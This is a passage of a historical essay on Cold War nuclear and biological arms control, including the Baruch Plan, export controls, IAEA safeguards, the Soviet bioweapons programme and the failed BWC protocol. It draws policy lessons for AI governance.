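The order of steps was the hardest problem. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits first, while the United States could keep making bombs and still withdraw. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their research and of their raw materials, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would have lost its weapons before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

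Baruch spent much of his effort trying to abolish the veto that let any permanent member of the Security Council block a punishment. Zaidi and Dafoe agree with critics at the time that the veto mattered little. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without a vote, and if they were unwilling to fight, abolishing the veto would not help.

Inspection was a deeper problem because visits thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown American planners where to bomb the Soviet Union. They would also have exposed a society that Stalin meant to keep closed. Inspection would therefore have made the Soviet Union less secure, whereas Jervis expected it to calm a rivalry.

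In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and their abstentions in practice killed it. Zaidi and Dafoe think that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb by August 1945. By mid-1946 the Truman administration had lost hope of an agreement, and both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda. If that reading of Stalin is right, the two countries were not in a trust dilemma, because the Soviet Union would have built the bomb even if it had trusted the United States. However, there is less evidence about Soviet motives than about American ones, and Zaidi and Dafoe rely mostly on sources about the United States.

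### The Soviet test and the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, several years before most American planners expected it. Groves had usually said the Soviets would need twenty years, and one American war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of wartime science, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. But secrecy rules kept them and other dissenters from arguing the point with influential people.

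Groves's confidence came partly from an attempt to keep uranium from other countries. The United States and Britain were buying up the world's supply through a joint trust, and in December 1945 he claimed that the trust controlled 97 percent of world output. He treated the effort as a state secret, so few people could question the conclusion he drew from it. But Beria's committee already had orders to exploit deposits in Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia. If the Soviets could open new mines, they didn't need to buy uranium on the existing market, so a large share of current output gave the Americans much less control than it seemed to.

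Several American generals and writers favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had an atomic bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that American complacency about Soviet progress dampened such talk, and that reliable intelligence could have prompted a war.

After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, the American debate turned to the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that some physicists had been proposing for years. In October the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme. On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered the work to continue. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller one in 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955.

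The 1949 test was a real surprise, and the January decision was a response to it. But the decision gave no office new authority over atomic energy, because the 1946 Act already let the president decide each year how much bomb-making the commission would do. The two countries then built more and bigger weapons. Together they had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. Because Congress had put atomic energy under state direction in 1946, a president could easily override cautious experts once a rival had caught up.

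### The partial loosening of 1954

Congress began to relax the 1946 rules about two years after the Soviet test. Public Law 235 (1951) allowed the commission to share some restricted data with other nations if the president approved. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that governments share peaceful nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 then let American companies own and operate reactors under licence and sell them to countries that signed cooperation agreements with the United States.

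International rivalry had justified the American government's monopoly on atomic energy, and it was later part of the reason Congress ended some of that monopoly. The Soviet Union connected a small power reactor to its grid in June 1954, and Britain was building a larger one. Secrecy no longer kept civilian reactors from the Soviet Union, but it did keep American companies out of a market that the government wanted them to lead.

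Even after the loosening, controls remained much tighter than in 1939. Disclosing restricted data was still a crime. According to the website President and the Bomb, the rules on making and holding weapons hardly changed. The government kept legal ownership of reactor fuel until 1964, and exporters later faced new restrictions on nuclear trade. Rivalry seems to have tightened controls that were then only partly relaxed, although a rule against publishing bomb designs would make sense even without a Soviet Union.

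Safety oversight became more formal as state ownership declined, because once companies could run reactors, somebody had to decide whether each design was safe enough to build. Public Law 703 (1954) provided for construction permits, public hearings and court review. The Atomic Energy Commission was also supposed to promote the industry it regulated, a conflict of interest that lasted until Congress split the commission up in the 1970s.

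### Rivalry, war, cost and ambition

Rivalry explains the timing of the Soviet Special Committee and the harshness of American secrecy much better than it explains some of the other controls. In February 1946 the press reported that Soviet spies had operated in Canada and the United States, and public support for sharing atomic knowledge fell while Congress was still writing the Atomic Energy Act.

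Rivalry explains government ownership less well. By 1945 the United States had spent almost $2 billion on plants that no company would have built for an untested weapon with one possible buyer. Britain, under pressure from the war, had paused its own programme and sent its experts to America. Even without a Soviet rival, Congress would have had to find a legal owner for the factories and stockpiles in 1946, and a government agency was the obvious candidate.

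Officials also used the rivalry to gain power at home. Groves may have leaked the spy stories, which increased support for the bill that would have left the military in charge. Zaidi and Dafoe say the leak could also have come from the FBI or the Justice Department. Secretary of State James Byrnes set up the committee on international control partly to keep atomic diplomacy away from Congress. After the war, the Air Force and the Navy fought over which should deliver the bombs.

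There is only modest evidence that one side's controls provoked the other's. Mostly, each country built weapons in response to the other's weapons. The best example of controls provoking controls is Flerov's discovery that articles on fission had disappeared from journals, which helped restart Soviet research during the war. This fits the security dilemma well, because the Americans were hiding their work from Germany, but their Soviet ally saw the secrecy as a threat.

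### What secrecy kept from whom

The Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress more successfully than from the Soviet Union. A 1944 memorandum from the Soviet security chief Merkulov mentions several sources with access to American research. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team, passed information to the Soviets from inside the project. *Soviet Atomic Espionage During World War II* (Nuclear Weapon Archive, 1998) describes Russian intelligence files, released in 1992, that contain an extraordinary amount of technical detail.

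Even censorship could give information away. Groves approved the publication of Smyth's account in August 1945, partly to define what people could discuss publicly. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. For the second edition, Groves cut a reference to an unexpected reactor problem. Soviet readers compared the two versions and saw what he had tried to hide.

In the United States, secrecy caused confusion about how many atomic bombs the country had. In January 1946 military planners designed an attack that required 196 bombs, including reserves, but at the end of that year the country had about seven. Truman was shocked to learn in 1947 how few there were.

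Secrecy still made a difference in at least one case, because physicists kept the carbon result from Germany. But they were hiding a single measurement from a country that had made its own mistake, which was easier than protecting the Manhattan Project, which employed many thousands of people, including committed spies. Even with stolen designs, the Soviet Union still had most of the work to do. It had to mine uranium, build reactors and train staff, which took four years and an enormous share of the resources of a ruined economy.

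### Does this history apply to AI?

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some writers take an institution as a model, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 to promote peaceful uses of atomic energy and inspect for military ones. Others borrow a concept such as deterrence, or cite the radical plans of 1946 to argue that governments can consider equally radical plans for AI today.

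Hatz mainly concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because we also learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is reasonable, but it makes the analogy very hard to fault. The review also includes only works that use nuclear history to advise on AI, so it can't show how many researchers considered the comparison and found it unhelpful.

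There are serious objections to comparing AI with atomic energy. Governments built and paid for the first atomic plants, while private companies lead AI development and sell AI to the public. Chips are harder to detect than radioactive uranium and large enrichment plants, and software can be copied. In 1945 everyone could see what an atomic bomb did to a city, but experts still disagree about the dangers of AI. Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra nuclear weapons lose much of their strategic value once a country can reliably retaliate, and that AI has no obvious threshold of this kind.

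These differences weaken some lessons more than others. The American nationalisation of atomic energy in 1946 is a poor guide to AI, because the government already owned almost everything it nationalised. A government that wanted the same control over AI would have to take it from some of the world's richest companies. The disagreement over the order of steps in the Baruch Plan applies more directly, because any agreement between a leader and a follower has to settle who gives up an advantage first, whether that is a stockpile of bombs or a lead in model training.

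Espionage may be a greater problem for AI than it was for atomic weapons, because a thief who took the weights of a finished model would need only enough chips to run it, while one who took bomb designs still needed a uranium industry. Hatz summarises an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord that even security as tight as that at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory, would let key ideas reach rivals. Developers therefore should not count on a long secret lead in which to make a powerful system safe.

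Writers also draw opposite conclusions from the failure of 1946. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted measures may be more feasible than a single international monopoly. Other researchers in Hatz's review think the superpowers could agree to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only after each had become vulnerable to the other. If so, an AI agreement would have to wait for a similar balance. One failed negotiation can't settle which view is right, especially since Stalin probably wanted a bomb whatever the terms.

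## Nuclear exports after India's 1974 test

Once the United States decided in 1954 to sell reactors abroad, it needed a way to stop buyers from using them to make bombs. The main method became safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Since 1974, governments have widened these inspections and tightened export licensing several times, usually after finding that a country had got round the existing rules. Of the historical cases, this one comes closest to a series of surprises that each led to more safety oversight. However, most of the rules don't apply to the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognizes as nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China).

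### A reactor for peaceful purposes

Canada agreed to provide India with a research reactor, CIRUS, before the IAEA existed, and the deal included no inspections. The United States supplied the reactor's heavy water. India had agreed in 1956 to use the water for peaceful research and power, according to *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a State Department cable from the day of the test.

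A reactor of this kind turns some of its uranium into plutonium. India extracted the plutonium from the spent fuel at its own plant and exploded a device in the Thar Desert on 18 May 1974. It called this a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and argued that the test was therefore consistent with its promises. The superpowers had made that argument easier by running their own programmes to dig canals or put out gas-well fires with nuclear explosives. War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War* counts 27 such American explosions and 122 Soviet ones. But as Abraham and Ramana point out, setting off a peaceful device is technically no different from setting off a weapon. American diplomats had told India so in 1970, and the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, had warned it not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device.

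The suppliers knew what India might do, and only the timing surprised them. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) traces the failure to predict the test to a lack of interest among senior American officials. In early 1972, several secret sources reported that a test was coming. That June, a Japanese diplomat correctly named the desert where it would take place, but American officials discounted the report because it wasn't his ministry's official view. An intelligence estimate in August put the chance that India had decided to test at "roughly even". Reporting then fell off, and five months before the explosion the American embassy thought an early test less likely than in previous years. According to a post-mortem in the Wilson Center archive, analysts had requested satellite photographs but never asked the photographic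 specialists to study them.

### The London guidelines

American officials had the idea of a suppliers' agreement before the test. In March 1974 a National Security Council committee proposed talks with other exporters about the two technologies that yield bomb material: enrichment, which concentrates the useful form of uranium, and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) shows that the test drew the secretary of state's attention to the issue. Kissinger had been dismissive of the NPT, but in August 1974 he approved secret approaches to Moscow and Paris.

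Seven governments met in London in April 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They agreed on guidelines that November, and the IAEA published them in February 1978. The guidelines included a "trigger list" of equipment and know-how. Before approving the sale of anything on it, a licensing officer could now require:

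- a promise from the buyer's government not to use it for any nuclear explosion, which disposed of India's argument;
- IAEA safeguards on the item;
- physical protection against theft;
- a say over resale, and over any enrichment above 20 percent in an exported plant.

An exporter could have demanded the same conditions before 1975, but a competitor might then have won the sale by offering easier terms. An earlier committee of suppliers had drawn up a list, but it did not cover technology, and France, a major exporter, was not on the committee. The new guidelines were not legally binding, but they made it harder for buyers to find easier terms elsewhere.

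The main weakness of the suppliers' rules was that they required inspections only of what a supplier had sold. A buyer could accept inspectors at an imported reactor and build bombs at an uninspected site nearby. Canada wanted "full-scope" safeguards, under which a buyer opens all its nuclear sites to inspectors. France had refused to sign the NPT and saw this as a way of imposing the treaty on others. Kissinger had promised Paris that the group would decide by consensus, so France was able to block the proposal. It did so again in 1977, when Britain and the Soviet Union proposed a joint draft that most other delegations supported (Nonproarchive, *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912*, 2023).

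After September 1977, the full group did not meet again until March 1991. In *Finally a functional regime*, Stewart (2025) blames both French resistance and the Carter administration, which cared mainly about reprocessing and set up an international study of it. Joseph Nye, the official in charge, later told Stewart that the study had put off the safeguards question.

Congress went further on its own with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The act required American officials to refuse reactors and fuel to any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers that kept any of its nuclear sites closed to inspectors, even if an older contract promised the supplies. But the president could overrule a refusal. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission voted unanimously against sending fuel to an Indian power station, but President Carter approved the shipment, partly to keep India's goodwill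 after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Senate upheld his decision by two votes.

Pakistan, meanwhile, was buying goods that no list covered. Factories use inverters, which control the frequency of an electric current, in many kinds of machinery, but high-frequency inverters can also drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Stewart found that Britain knew by 1976 that Pakistan might be looking for inverters. Britain did not decide to control them until October 1978, after a trade official had complained about the effect on ordinary business, and it then had to ask other manufacturing countries one at a time to do the same. By that year Pakistan had working centrifuges.

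### Why Washington and Moscow cooperated

Although the United States and the Soviet Union were each other's main enemy, their nuclear export policies were similar. When Kissinger worried about looking like "everyone's maiden aunt", his staff suggested recruiting Moscow first. His deputy Robert Ingersoll observed that Soviet export policy was at least as restrictive as American policy in every area.

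The simplest explanation is that the rules targeted other countries, not either superpower. An embargo on Soviet reactors would have made Moscow less secure, but a rule that kept bombs from South Africa or West Germany suited both governments. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work is discussed in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), call this collusion. In their theory, the superpowers cooperated to share the cost of enforcement and to avoid being exploited by each other, since if only one had refused to sell, the other could have gained a grateful customer.

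The historian Leopoldo Nuti objects that the collusion theory leaves out too much of the Cold War. By his account, the Soviet Union most feared a nuclear West Germany, and the superpowers had to accept the status quo in Europe once each could destroy the other. The two explanations are compatible, since both superpowers could have wanted fewer nuclear states for Nuti's reasons and needed an agreement to get there for the reasons the collusion theory gives.

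Cooperation sometimes went well beyond export rules. In August 1977 the Soviet Union gave the United States information about a South African nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, at the risk of exposing a spy. The Americans checked the information, and Western pressure stopped preparations for a test, though South Africa still built six bombs.

Rivalry did limit cooperation on export controls. When Canada cut off India's reactor supplies after the 1974 test, the Soviet Union replaced it as a supplier, although it sold only goods under safeguards. And when Britain sought help to keep inverters from reaching Pakistan, it left Moscow out because it feared the Soviets would use the information to draw Pakistan closer.

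### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had joined the NPT in 1969, so full-scope safeguards already applied there. IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad twice a year. They saw the facilities Iraq had declared, which took up little more than a quarter of the site.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to open everything to inspection. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) describes what the inspectors found. In May, the first team found bombed buildings stripped of equipment. At a second site, Tarmiya, which Iraq said was a transformer factory, the team noticed a power supply far too large for one. Veterans of the Manhattan Project studied the team's photographs and helped identify an enrichment method that the United States had abandoned in the 1940s. In June, inspectors chased a convoy of nearly a hundred vehicles and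 photographed the huge magnets it was carrying. Iraq then admitted to having almost 400 tonnes of unreported uranium. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992) estimated that the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and that the plant had put Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed on two major changes in 1992. It adopted a list of controlled dual-use goods, which have both ordinary and nuclear uses. Licensing officers could now refuse to approve the export of an inverter under a common rule, and members began to tell each other about refusals, which made it harder for a buyer turned down in one country to try another. The group also made full-scope safeguards a condition of any significant new nuclear sale to a country outside the five recognized nuclear-weapon states.

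Iraq was only part of the reason the suppliers tightened export controls. They reconvened in March 1991, two months before the first inspectors reached Tuwaitha, so the inspectors' discoveries cannot have prompted the meeting, though they probably made agreement easier. The chairman of the group that wrote the dual-use list said officials had known about the problem for years. The end of the Cold War also helped, as did France's decision to join the NPT, which removed the French objection to full-scope safeguards.

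Inspectors waited longer for new powers. Under the older agreements, they mostly checked the material a state declared, at places it had declared. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which a state can sign on top of its existing agreement. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) explains that it is meant to let the agency look for undeclared activities too. A state must report on its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research and its factories for centrifuge parts. Inspectors can ask for access at 24 hours' notice, or less if they are already on a site, which would have let them ask to see the other three-quarters of Tuwaitha. They can also take swabs to look for traces of nuclear material.

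This is fairly pure safety oversight, but governments can decline it. The IAEA (2025) reports that 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had protocols in force by June 2025. The agency has confirmed for only 75 states that all nuclear material is in peaceful use, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from a European enrichment company to Pakistan in the 1970s. He later sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* describes how the *BBC China*, a German-flagged ship carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya, made an unscheduled stop in Italy on 4 October 2003. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him.

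Khan's network had evaded the suppliers' rules by working through middlemen and countries outside the group. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, adopted on 28 April 2004, was meant to close that gap. Unlike the guidelines, it binds every member of the UN. It requires states to control exports, goods in transit, re-exports and the financing of such trade, and to punish violations. Where a government has passed the necessary laws, customs officers can hold a container that is only passing through the country, and prosecutors can charge brokers. Malaysia, where a factory had made parts for Libya, did not pass such a law until 2010.

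Work on Resolution 1540 began before Khan's exposure. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540*, President George W. Bush announced the plan at the UN in 2003, and an American draft was circulating among the permanent members by December. Fourth Freedom Forum's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation and the United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* credits the September 2001 attacks as well as Khan. Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets* reports Bush's statement that intelligence agencies had pieced together the picture of Khan's network over several years. His confession was therefore much less of a shock to the government that wrote the draft than to the public.

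### The waiver for India

Under the 1992 rule, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group could make almost no nuclear sales to India, because India had nuclear weapons and kept its military sites closed to inspectors. In 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to change this. Congress amended American law in 2006, and on 6 September 2008 the group exempted India from the requirement for full-scope safeguards. In return, India separated its civilian sites from its military ones, agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection, and repeated its promise not to test. Licensing officers could then approve exports of fuel and reactors to the inspected sites, while the other sites stayed closed to inspectors.

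This decision did not follow a surprise. The Bush administration wanted to help India become a major power, largely in the hope that it would balance China. It also wanted reactor sales and a closer partnership with a large democracy, but competition with China explains why Washington made an exception for India and refused one to Pakistan. China expressed doubts about the waiver but did not block it. It later supplied Pakistan with two more reactors, which it said an older contract covered. China had been building reactors there since the 1990s, so the waiver was probably more an excuse for supplying these two than a new reason to do so. Since 2016, China has also opposed India's membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

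Supporters of the waiver argued that it brought more Indian reactors under inspection than any embargo had. Critics replied that imported fuel for power stations would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs, and that a country which had never signed the NPT was getting the benefits of membership. The National Security Archive writes that the waiver "haunts the nonproliferation regime".

Both sides have a point, but the waiver's effect on India's arsenal is hard to isolate. By outside estimates, the arsenal grew from 60 or 70 warheads around 2008 to about 180 in 2025. Pakistan's grew at a similar pace without a waiver, which suggests that fuel imports were not decisive, unless Pakistan was building in response to India. The waiver more clearly damaged the rule itself, because other governments now know that the Nuclear Suppliers Group will set aside its central condition if a powerful member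 wants it to.

### Which programmes escaped

The written rules do look like a ratchet. Governments added to them in 1978, 1992, 1997 and 2004, and apart from the Indian waiver have removed little. The guidelines stayed in force even during the 13 years when the suppliers did not meet. The Security Council gave the committee that oversees Resolution 1540 a two-year mandate, and has since extended it to 2032. One reason is that a group that decides by consensus is slow to tighten its rules, as France showed, but just as slow to repeal them. The danger has also lasted, so the rules might have survived without any ratchet.

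Several nuclear programmes advanced despite export controls. Israel never joined the NPT, and Kissinger tolerated its programme. North Korea joined, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Pakistan benefited from American rivalry with the Soviet Union. Because aid to the Afghan resistance went through Pakistan, the Reagan administration gave the country $3.2 billion and obtained a six-year waiver of nuclear sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association. Export licensing failed to prevent Iraq's programme, which ended because of a war and the inspections that followed.

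Inspection is easier to reverse than written rules because it depends on the consent of the inspected state. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021. The IAEA (2026) reported that it stopped all field inspections in Iran in February 2026 and that by June it still could not account for highly enriched uranium that Iran had declared. Iran's safeguards agreement remained legally in force throughout.

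## Biological weapons: a ban without inspection

Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or toxins to harm people, animals or crops. The treaty that bans them has no inspectors, although the Soviet Union violated it from the day it took effect. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, gained new powers after Iraq deceived them.

### Nixon's renunciation and the 1972 convention

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, calls the move highly unusual and unanticipated. Nixon acted without a treaty or a Soviet concession, partly because his government thought the weapons had little military use. By the end of 1972 the United States had destroyed its stockpiles.

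Britain had meanwhile proposed a treaty on biological weapons, separate from the talks on chemical ones. The Soviet Union opposed this until 1971. The two superpowers then negotiated the final text and removed the British draft's provisions for on-site inspection and a ban on research. Moscow would not consider on-site inspection under any treaty until 1986, according to CISSM (2019), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, so it probably had less reason to insist on inspection.

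The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972 and in force since March 1975, was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. It forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, so the same flask of anthrax can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant. A member that suspects another of cheating can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

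### The Soviet decision to expand

At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its programme. The programme, which dated from 1928, had stagnated, and some officers had wanted to close it because nuclear weapons seemed to make it pointless.

In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) credits two men with reviving the Soviet programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up with Western genetics. He reportedly said that party leaders would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one new weapon. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, needed a reason to keep it. Both could argue that the Americans would use genetic engineering to make deadlier germs.

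Soviet officials also distrusted Nixon's announcement. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories and complained that the tour was superficial. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told weapons scientists that the United States was still making biological weapons.

American agencies had encouraged that belief. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed false information about American research to Soviet intelligence, and after November 1969 a double agent reported that a secret offensive programme continued. The White House learned of the operation only in 1971, and it had stopped by the middle of that year. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme, wrote that the deception may have led to the expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years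 later Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He noted that Soviet leadership papers never mention it, but those papers date from 1986 to 1992 and are weak evidence of what anyone believed in 1971.

Inspection might have reassured Soviet leaders if they believed the Americans were cheating, but if they saw a chance to gain a weapon nobody else had, they would have refused inspectors whatever the Americans did. The second explanation seems stronger. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the American programme was over, and that generals hoped to surprise the United States in a nuclear war. However, the documents on the decision are still secret.

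Either way, this case fits poorly with the idea that a rival's surprise deployment leads to tighter control. Nixon's surprise was an act of restraint, and the Soviets feared weapons that American scientists might one day make.

### Biopreparat

The 15th Directorate of the Soviet General Staff took control of the new programme. Biopreparat, an organisation founded in 1973 that posed as part of the civilian drug industry, did much of the research. CISSM (2013) describes layers of cover at each institute. Local people were told that the institute did civilian work, and most people with some access to its secrets were told that it worked on biological defence. Only a few officially knew that the purpose was attack. At Vector, a virus institute with 4,200 staff, 30 people officially knew.

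The programme was the largest of its kind in history. It had 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the 2012 history in Strategic Studies Quarterly. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research and production facilities, including at least seven or eight plants kept ready for wartime. Those plants could have started producing thousands of tons of germs within a year of an order. By 1990 the military had tested 13 agents for use in weapons, but its stockpiles still held only strains that had not been genetically modified, and its bombers could not have delivered them to any part of the United States except Alaska.

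The program was huge, secret and directed by the state, with very little safety oversight. One Biopreparat project produced safety practices for work on the new strains, but no legislature or outside body could check whether anyone followed them. Even the country's leaders depended on what the military told them, and Leitenberg found that officers habitually lied to the Politburo.

### Sverdlovsk and Pasechnik

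In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed dozens of people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times, and Soviet diplomats replied that the complaints were harming the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials had no right to visit the plant, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation by the Security Council.

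Western intelligence agencies gathered more evidence in the 1980s, but their leaders did not act on it until Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989. Pasechnik had run a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed an effort ten times as large as British and American intelligence had estimated.

The British and American governments dealt with the violation privately because they did not want to weaken President Mikhail Gorbachev, who was losing control of his country. They raised it with Soviet leaders as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it.

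Those papers also contain some of the best evidence that inspection can change a government's behaviour. In November 1986 the Politburo discussed its biological weapons because it expected a future chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors. It planned to destroy the stockpiles and bomb-filling machines, which would have been hard to explain to them, but to keep the research, which it could pass off as defensive. This would have left the ability to make new weapons largely intact. The military delayed, and destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989.

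### The trilateral visits

In January 1991 Gorbachev let British and American experts visit four Biopreparat institutes. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits, describes them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). Long negotiations over the terms had given the hosts time to clean up. At one institute they closed the plague laboratories, citing quarantine rules. At another, technicians said they were working on smallpox, but senior officials contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said a set of enclosed milling machines was for grinding salt.

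Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention, and ordered an end to the programme. In September, after further defections, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on a new round of visits. British and American teams went to four Russian sites in late 1993 and early 1994 and found signs of weapons work since 1975 at three of them, such as hardened production buildings and chambers for testing airborne germs. The teams never entered the military laboratories.

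Russia insisted on return visits, and its inspectors went to two sites owned by the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer feared for its trade secrets and agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to harm the company, and a British firm that received the Russians with help from government advisers had little difficulty, but the American drug industry was still alarmed. Meanwhile, Russian negotiators demanded that all sides settle rules and definitions before any military site opened. The talks ended in 1996, and the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders twenty years later.

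### The protocol of 2001

From 1995 to 2001, members of the convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits, and an international organisation to administer both. The final draft, described in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002), would have required governments to declare their defence programmes, their high-security laboratories and certain production plants. Inspectors could have made up to 120 randomly chosen visits a year, with no more than seven in any one country, and investigated suspected violations.

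On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that no changes could make it acceptable. USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives his reasons. He argued that almost any sizeable biological laboratory can do weapons work, and that the United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of relevant sites. A cheater could use a laboratory that it did not have to declare, while inspectors would mostly visit countries with large industries and little reason to cheat. American officials had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not give reliable information.

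Mahley argued that visits would put secrets at risk too. An inspector who saw the layout and capacity of a drug plant could work out its efficiency and the size of its market. Detailed declarations would also have exposed sensitive parts of the American biodefence programme, the largest in the world. Zanders and colleagues add that some of this work was secret and of questionable legality under the convention, and that the government's unwillingness to open it to scrutiny was another reason for the rejection.

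The United States also put export controls ahead of oversight. Iran and several other countries wanted the protocol to abolish the Australia Group, an informal arrangement through which mostly Western governments coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. The United States would not give up those controls.

Most other governments disagreed with the American decision. More than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks had just backed the draft as the basis for a final agreement, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*. The Clinton administration had seen the protocol as a way to make cheating riskier and more expensive, which is a more realistic aim than proving compliance, and had not expected it to do the latter. Kelly, who favoured stronger verification, doubted that any existing procedure could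 establish whether Russia had given up its weapons.

In *The BWC Protocol*, Ward (2004) argues that the talks would have failed even if the United States had not rejected the protocol. Russia wanted to treat possession of germs below certain quantities as legitimate, and to bar evidence from defectors, which would have excluded everything Pasechnik had said. Ward may be right, since agreeing on a basis for talks is easier than agreeing on a treaty, but his claim was never tested because the United States left the talks early.

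The two old rivals, Russia and the United States, also each opposed part of the inspection that Sverdlovsk had shown was needed. During the talks, Russia would accept investigations of suspicious facilities but not of suspicious outbreaks of disease. At a conference in late 2001, the United States proposed investigations of outbreaks but objected to letting the investigators into facilities.

That conference met soon after someone had mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. The attack didn't change the American position on inspection. The United States called for national criminal laws, better security for dangerous germs and a code of ethics for scientists. On the last day, it proposed ending the mandate for the protocol talks, and the meeting broke up without a final declaration. The convention now has 189 members, and none has withdrawn, as *International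 Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes. The United States and Russia still accuse each other of violating it.

### Why chemical weapons were easier to inspect

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the inspectors that the biological treaty lacks. They make routine visits to chemical plants and watch governments destroy their stockpiles. Mahley attributed the difference to how companies make the ingredients. Economics limits production to a fairly small number of plants, which need recognisable equipment because the chemicals are so toxic and corrosive. An undeclared plant is therefore suspicious in itself. Governments also finished this treaty after the Soviet Union had begun to accept on-site inspection. The treaty has not stopped all cheating, since Syria used chemical weapons after joining. No member has ever used its right to demand a surprise "challenge" inspection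 of another, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

### What AI researchers take from the convention

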